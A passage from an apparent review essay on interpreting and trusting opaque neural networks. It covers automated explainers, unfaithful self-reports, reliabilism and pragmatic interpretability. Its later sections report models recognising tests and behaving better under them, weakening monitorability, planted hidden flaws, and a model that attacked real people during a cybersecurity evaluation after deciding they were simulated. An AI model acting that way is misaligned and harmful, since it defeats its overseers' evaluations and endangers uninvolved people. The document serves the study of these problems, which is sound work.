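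Even a description with a high score can be wrong. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested the descriptions with the highest GPT-4 scores. They found high error rates and little or no evidence that the units had the causal role the descriptions suggested. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's more recent method includes an intervention in the test itself, but it produced no reliable description for most of the weights they examined.

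Other researchers train a model to put activations into words. For *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt recorded a model's activations as it processed instructions, such as "answer in a certain style". They then trained a copy of the model to answer questions about the activations without seeing the instructions. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) used more varied training for their *Activation Oracles*, which matched or beat the best earlier methods on three of four tasks. The oracles could also recover facts that a network had learned in additional training, even when those facts did not appear in the text it was processing.

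A fluent description of a network's activations may not be based on those activations. In *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Millicent Li and colleagues found that methods for producing such descriptions could succeed on existing benchmarks without access to the network's internals. The descriptions often reflected information already in the describing model.

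Suppose we ask the describing model about a network's activations on a text about the Eiffel Tower, and it mentions Paris. It may have got this from the activations or from its own knowledge of geography. We could test this by training the network to place the tower in Rome and asking the describing model again. If it still mentions Paris, that answer probably did not come from the activations.

Agents can also choose and run experiments. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that investigates units in image networks. It forms a hypothesis about what a unit responds to, generates or edits images to test it, and revises its description based on the results. The system sometimes showed confirmation bias, keeping an initial hypothesis that it should have rejected.

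In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the harder problem of finding a hidden flaw that researchers had deliberately trained into a language model. The agent questioned the model and examined its features. A single investigation found the flaw 13% of the time, and combining the findings of many investigations raised this to 42%. Because the researchers had created the flaw, they could tell when the agent was right, which is rarely possible with a flaw that arises by accident.

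### Models that report on themselves

We could also ask a model how it arrived at an answer, but its explanation can be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. Their attribution graph had shown that it instead combined a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit.

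Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this reasoning reveals what influences the answer by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's mentioned it 39% of the time.

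Training can make such reports less informative. Google reported in October 2026 that a penalty on written reasoning made models mention their shortcuts less. A model that mentions fewer shortcuts may still take just as many, so judging the training by the written reasoning alone could overstate how well it worked.

Self-reports are sometimes informative, however. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey changed a model's activations by adding a direction that represented a concept, then asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. The text did not reveal the concept, so the model could not have got the answer from it. But a model's ability to detect an artificial change to its activations is very different from an ability to describe its ordinary reasoning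 correctly.

Barez and colleagues discuss ways to validate a model's self-reports. Hints and added concepts are useful because researchers know what the model should report. If a model explains why it recommended a medical treatment, nobody has a known answer to compare the explanation with.

### An opaque explainer

All of these tools face the same objection. The model that explains a network is itself a large network that nobody fully understands. If we cannot trust a network until someone explains it, we will need another model to explain the explainer, and so on. A model that explains itself doesn't solve the problem, because the explanation is one more output of the same opaque network.

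One reply is that we can check a claim without understanding where it came from. For example, nobody had to understand Claude to check its proof of the Riemann hypothesis, but mathematicians did have to trust the programs that checked it. Breitner (2026), who developed one of these programs, explains in *Riemann con leche* that Lean relies on a small component called the kernel to check every proof. Because the kernel could contain an error, Lean's developers recommend using several independent checkers as well.

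In 2026, AI models became very good at finding errors in such programs. Breitner responded by writing a checker that comes with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that it cannot accept a false proof. The chain of checks therefore ends with a few programs that people can examine and the axioms of set theory.

We can often check a claim about a network against the network itself. Running the network shows exactly what it does in a given case, and we can run it without understanding it. How much such a check settles depends on the claim.

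| Claim by an explaining model | Possible check | What the check leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The network will answer "Austin" to this prompt | Run it | Nothing about that prompt |
| Replacing the Texas features with California ones will change the answer to "Sacramento" | Make the change and run it | Whether another explanation predicts the same result |
| This feature is active only for Texas | Look for exceptions in a large sample of text | Rare exceptions |
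| The network has no hidden flaw of a certain kind | Search for one | Flaws that the search missed |
| The network intends to deceive its users | Derive predictions about its behaviour and test them | Whether "intends" is the right description |

Claims about every possible input are hard to establish even when they are easy to state. If we test the claim about Texas on 1,000 randomly chosen texts and find no exceptions, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such texts are exceptions. A billion such texts could still include nearly three million exceptions. A formal proof could rule them out, but Gross and colleagues found that proofs about even very small transformers quickly become either long or weak.

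A search that finds nothing may also be very weak evidence that a network has no flaw. Suppose we think there is a 50% chance that a network has the kind of flaw Bricken and colleagues planted. We use an agent that finds such a flaw 13% of the time and never reports one that is not there. If it finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls only to about 47%. With a 42% detection rate, it falls to about 37%.

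Checks can also lose their value if developers train the explaining model to pass them, because the model might learn to make errors the checks do not detect instead of learning to explain accurately. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping some checks out of training and by choosing for themselves which claims to check.

The reply to the regress therefore works well for claims about particular outputs and interventions, less well for claims about all inputs, and least well for claims that something is absent. Even where it works, it gives us a reason to believe a claim without helping us understand it. A researcher with 10,000 well-tested feature labels can look up any of them. To use them to understand the network, she would have to combine them to answer questions that no single label answers, and do this better than the labelling model does on its own.

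## Relying on a network without an explanation

People often have good reason to believe answers they cannot explain. Most of us trust a calculator without knowing how it works out a square root, because calculators have nearly always been right. Users might be able to rely on a large network in the same way, even if no one can explain it. They would need evidence that it usually gives the right answer and that it will keep doing so in the conditions where they use it.

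### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek defend this kind of trust for computer simulations with their computational reliabilism. They start from Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman gives the example of an espresso machine. A bad machine may make one good cup by luck, but the next will probably be worse, whereas a reliable machine will probably make another good one.

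For Goldman, the process only has to be reliable, whether or not anyone can show that it is. Durán and Formanek also require researchers to have reasons to trust any test they use to show that a simulation is reliable. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends.

Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence. The first combines verification, which shows that the program solves the model's equations correctly, with validation, which compares its results with measurements. The second is robustness analysis, which checks whether differently built models agree. The third is the past successes and failures of the techniques researchers use, and the fourth is expert knowledge. They consider expert knowledge weak on its own, though it matters more in fields such as climate science, where data for validation are scarce.

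### Which evidence carries over to networks

Verification adds little for a trained network, which has no equations to approximate, and robustness analysis carries over only in part. Marco Ajelli and colleagues simulated an epidemic in Italy twice, once by modeling individual people and once by modeling populations linked by travel. Both simulations put the peak at nearly the same time, and because they made different assumptions, their agreement is a good reason to trust the date. Researchers can easily train ten networks and compare them, but if all ten learned from the same data, they may agree because they share a mistake.

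Experts still choose a network's training data and labels, and a doctor who can't program can judge whether a diagnosis makes sense. But nobody chooses the network's assumptions about the world, as experts do when they build a simulation, so the case for relying on the network has to rest mostly on validation. Developers usually validate a network on examples they kept out of training, and these often come from the same collection as the training data.

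### How a high score can mislead

Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning and warns against relying on accuracy alone. His example is a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs, about 1,120 of which showed people with no convictions. The network scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When Wu and Zhang retrained the network with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original network had detected some real difference between the two sets of photographs.

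Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, which the network does not account for. He wants evidence of good technical performance, but also of a sound connection to scientific concepts and theories, and of acceptance by the relevant communities after debate and replication.

His verdict is sensible but hard to derive from reliability alone. If the network were right about 95% of strangers, a strict reliabilist would have to accept its answers, however bad the theory behind it. A better objection is that its reliability depends on which people it is applied to. Suppose it is right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else. In the photograph collection, where about two in five people had convictions or were wanted, more than 90% of the people it labelled criminal would be criminals. Among 10,000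 people of whom 100 are criminals, it would correctly label 95 people criminal and wrongly label 495, so only about 16% of those labels would be correct.

Durán accepts that a system may be reliable only in some places. He describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommends cancer treatments, as successful in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

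### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A network can also be reliable for reasons unrelated to its subject. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, discusses a classifier that detects Covid-19 in chest X-rays. Its developers took the X-rays of patients with Covid from one source and those of patients without it from another. The two sets differed in the amount of space above the patients' shoulders, and the classifier learned to use this difference.

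Vandenburgh compares such a classifier to a stopped clock that shows 8:14. Someone who looks at it at 8:14 has a true belief and a good reason for it, but does not know the time, because the belief could easily have been false. Vandenburgh argues that we should trust a network only if we are in a position to know that its outputs are correct. This requires the network to use the right features and to stay right if circumstances change slightly. High accuracy does not guarantee either. For example, if 2% of patients have a disease, a program that never reports it is right 98% of the time.

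A reliabilist can reply that irrelevant features matter only if they make the network less accurate in practice. In a hospital where nothing ever changed, the two views would give different advice about a classifier that was accurate for the wrong reason. In most hospitals, staff and equipment change, which could make such a classifier less accurate, so a reliabilist also has reason to worry about its use of the space above the shoulders.

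### Instruments and experts

Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, asks what could justify scientists in relying on a network. He first argues that its record on test data is not enough. Networks that do equally well in tests can behave very differently in use. In many fields, unusual cases are so varied, and together so common, that no test set covers them. Scientists who understood the networks could discard those that had learned the wrong thing, but the networks are too opaque for them to do this.

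A long track record sometimes justifies relying on something unexplained. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before anyone knew how it relieved pain. Their experience was a good guide to later use because every tablet contains the same substance and human bodies hardly change from one decade to the next. A language model's record is a weaker guide, because developers replace models every few months and users keep finding new things to ask them.

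Duede then considers whether scientists could trust a network as they trust an instrument. A mercury thermometer works because of a physical regularity, and a simulation follows a procedure based on a theory. Duede argues that scientists have neither basis for trusting the process inside a network. For example, no known law connects the parameters of a medical network to the right diagnosis, and nobody derived those parameters from a theory of disease.

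Scientists also trust one another's answers without checking them all. Duede thinks we are normally entitled to presume that experts are honest and follow good practice. On Duede's view, we cannot trust networks in the same way, because our relation to a network's processing is different from our relation to an expert's reasoning. We can ask a doctor for reasons, and other doctors have the training to judge them. A language model can also generate reasons, but they may describe a method it did not use, as Claude's explanation of how it had added 36 and 59 did.

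Duede concludes that scientists can be justified in relying on networks, but that the justification must be of a new kind. Scientists can still borrow methods from both older kinds without contradicting his argument. They can calibrate a network on known cases, as they would an instrument, and get a second opinion on its answers, as they would with an expert's.

### Skill as a kind of understanding

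People who use a language model every day learn how to phrase requests and which answers to double-check. Some philosophers would count this as understanding. Stuart's *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding, Applied to the Case of AI-Assisted Science* describes Johannes Lenhard's view that pragmatic understanding consists of abilities, such as being able to predict and control a thing.

Stuart thinks that abilities alone are not enough for understanding. Someone with excellent eyesight sees more detail than other people but does not understand more. Experts who can find a tumour in an X-ray do understand something, even if they cannot describe their method, because they learned the skill through effort and can direct how they use it. Stuart cites a four-year study of ecologists, who often developed skills before anyone had made the methods explicit. On this account, scientists can gain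 pragmatic understanding by working with AI, although the AI itself has none.

One objection is that a skill may fail in new conditions. For example, a phrase that always produced short answers from one model may have no effect on the next version. Stuart partly answers this by regarding a skill as more developed the better it withstands changes in the environment. On this view, a user whose tricks work on only one model has only limited skill.

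Users may not discover the limits of their skill with a network until something goes wrong. An explanation can reveal those limits in advance. When Gao and colleagues worked out how a small model closes brackets, they could predict that it would make mistakes on long nested lists. Someone who had used the model successfully on hundreds of short lists would have had no warning of those mistakes.

### Pragmatic interpretability

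Some interpretability researchers have also stopped waiting for complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, describes a change of direction by the Google DeepMind team led by Neel Nanda, who helped explain the network that adds on a circle. Progress towards reverse-engineering whole networks had disappointed the team. It now starts with a goal that matters for the safety of future AI and picks a "proxy task", a measurable problem in today's models that should show progress towards that goal. The team tries simple methods first, such as changing the prompt, and uses complicated ones only if those fail.

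The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and had judged them largely by how closely they reproduced a model's activations using few features. Better scores on this measure did not show what the method was good for, and proxy tasks were more informative. The team had expected classifiers built from interpretable features to do better on unfamiliar kinds of data, but they mostly did not. Sparse autoencoders did, however, help people discover things they had not thought to look for.

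A proxy task can also test understanding. In one experiment, some researchers trained a hidden goal into a model, and others who did not know the goal tried to find it. A team can also predict what an intervention will do and then try it.

The main danger is that researchers may get better at the proxy task without getting closer to the goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches models only when they openly write that they should lie. It would do well on a test full of such admissions but miss strategic deception.

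It is also hard to predict what basic research will be useful for. The team aims to limit open-ended exploration to about two weeks before looking for a proxy task, though it accepts that the best limit varies. It took several teams years to explain how networks perform modular addition, and a strict limit might have ended that work early. The team wants some basic research to continue, and calls it one bet among several.

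### Six orientations

Barez and colleagues count pragmatic interpretability as one of six orientations in the field. The table includes their ratings of how well each orientation scales and how well it works on a model that deceives people.

| Orientation | Main aim | Measure of success | Scalability | Robustness to deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic | Useful safety measures without complete understanding | Performance on proxy tasks | High | Medium |
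| Ambitious | Complete causal understanding | Faithful explanations that let people predict the model | Low | High |
| Developmental | Explaining how mechanisms form in training | Signs of sudden change that match the formation of mechanisms | Low | Unknown |
| Across time | Predicting and controlling future behaviour through training | Accurate forecasts and effective interventions | Medium | Unknown |
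| Introspective | Models that explain themselves | Self-reports that match the mechanisms | High | Low |
| Automated | Discovery on a large scale | Coverage and faithfulness, among others | Medium | Low |

Barez and colleagues recommend the pragmatic orientation for immediate safety measures and the ambitious one for guaranteeing, in the long term, that a model has no harmful behaviour, though they say researchers can combine orientations. Their ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they rate the ambitious orientation highly for what complete understanding would offer, which nobody has. For now, people deciding whether to use a large model depend mostly on tests.

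### When a model recognises a test

Tests are a poor guide to a model's ordinary behavior if it behaves differently when tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 8% of the cases it does not classify as tests and in none of the cases it does. If it classifies 95% of test cases as tests, there will be only about four failures in 1,000 test cases. In 1,000 cases of ordinary use, if it classifies none as tests, there will be about 80. A larger test would not correct this, because the proportion of failures would stay the same.

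Developers can also monitor a model in use, typically by having another AI system review its actions and written reasoning. But this safeguard may be getting weaker too. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models before release, and according to its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), these tests indicate that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening.

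A model can also mistake reality for a test. During one of AISI's cybersecurity evaluations in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test merely because the model reasoned that nothing was real.

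### What knowledge of internals could add

Researchers can sometimes change whether a model recognises a test. On Anthropic's usual tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model becoming much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activations that represented this recognition. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They understood the model very incompletely, but well enough to show that the first result was misleading.

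The second result may also differ from the rate in ordinary use, because the intervention only partly suppressed the recognition and changing a model's activations can have side effects. Researchers could check for side effects by making random changes of the same size and seeing whether misbehaviour rises as much.

A model's internals can also show that it recognises a test when it does not say so. Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review transcripts of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, the interpretability readings linked recognition of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company says little about how far, or in which direction, this changed the model's behaviour. Without this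 information, readers cannot tell how much to adjust the test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published before that model's release, lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

After an incident, investigators also need to know why a model acted as it did, and Google DeepMind considers studying the model's internals a promising way to find out. Mythos 5 gave invalid written reasons for treating people as simulated, so investigators could not tell from those reasons whether it had really mistaken the people for part of the test. Its activations might help, if researchers first showed that they can use activations to tell whether a model has made such a mistake in cases where they already know the answer.

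None of these uses requires a complete explanation. A hospital that suspects its X-ray classifier relies on the space above patients' shoulders can crop that space out of the images and see whether the answers change, without knowing what every unit in the classifier does. If they do change, the hospital should expect more mistakes wherever staff position patients differently, even if the classifier has been right about nearly every patient so far.
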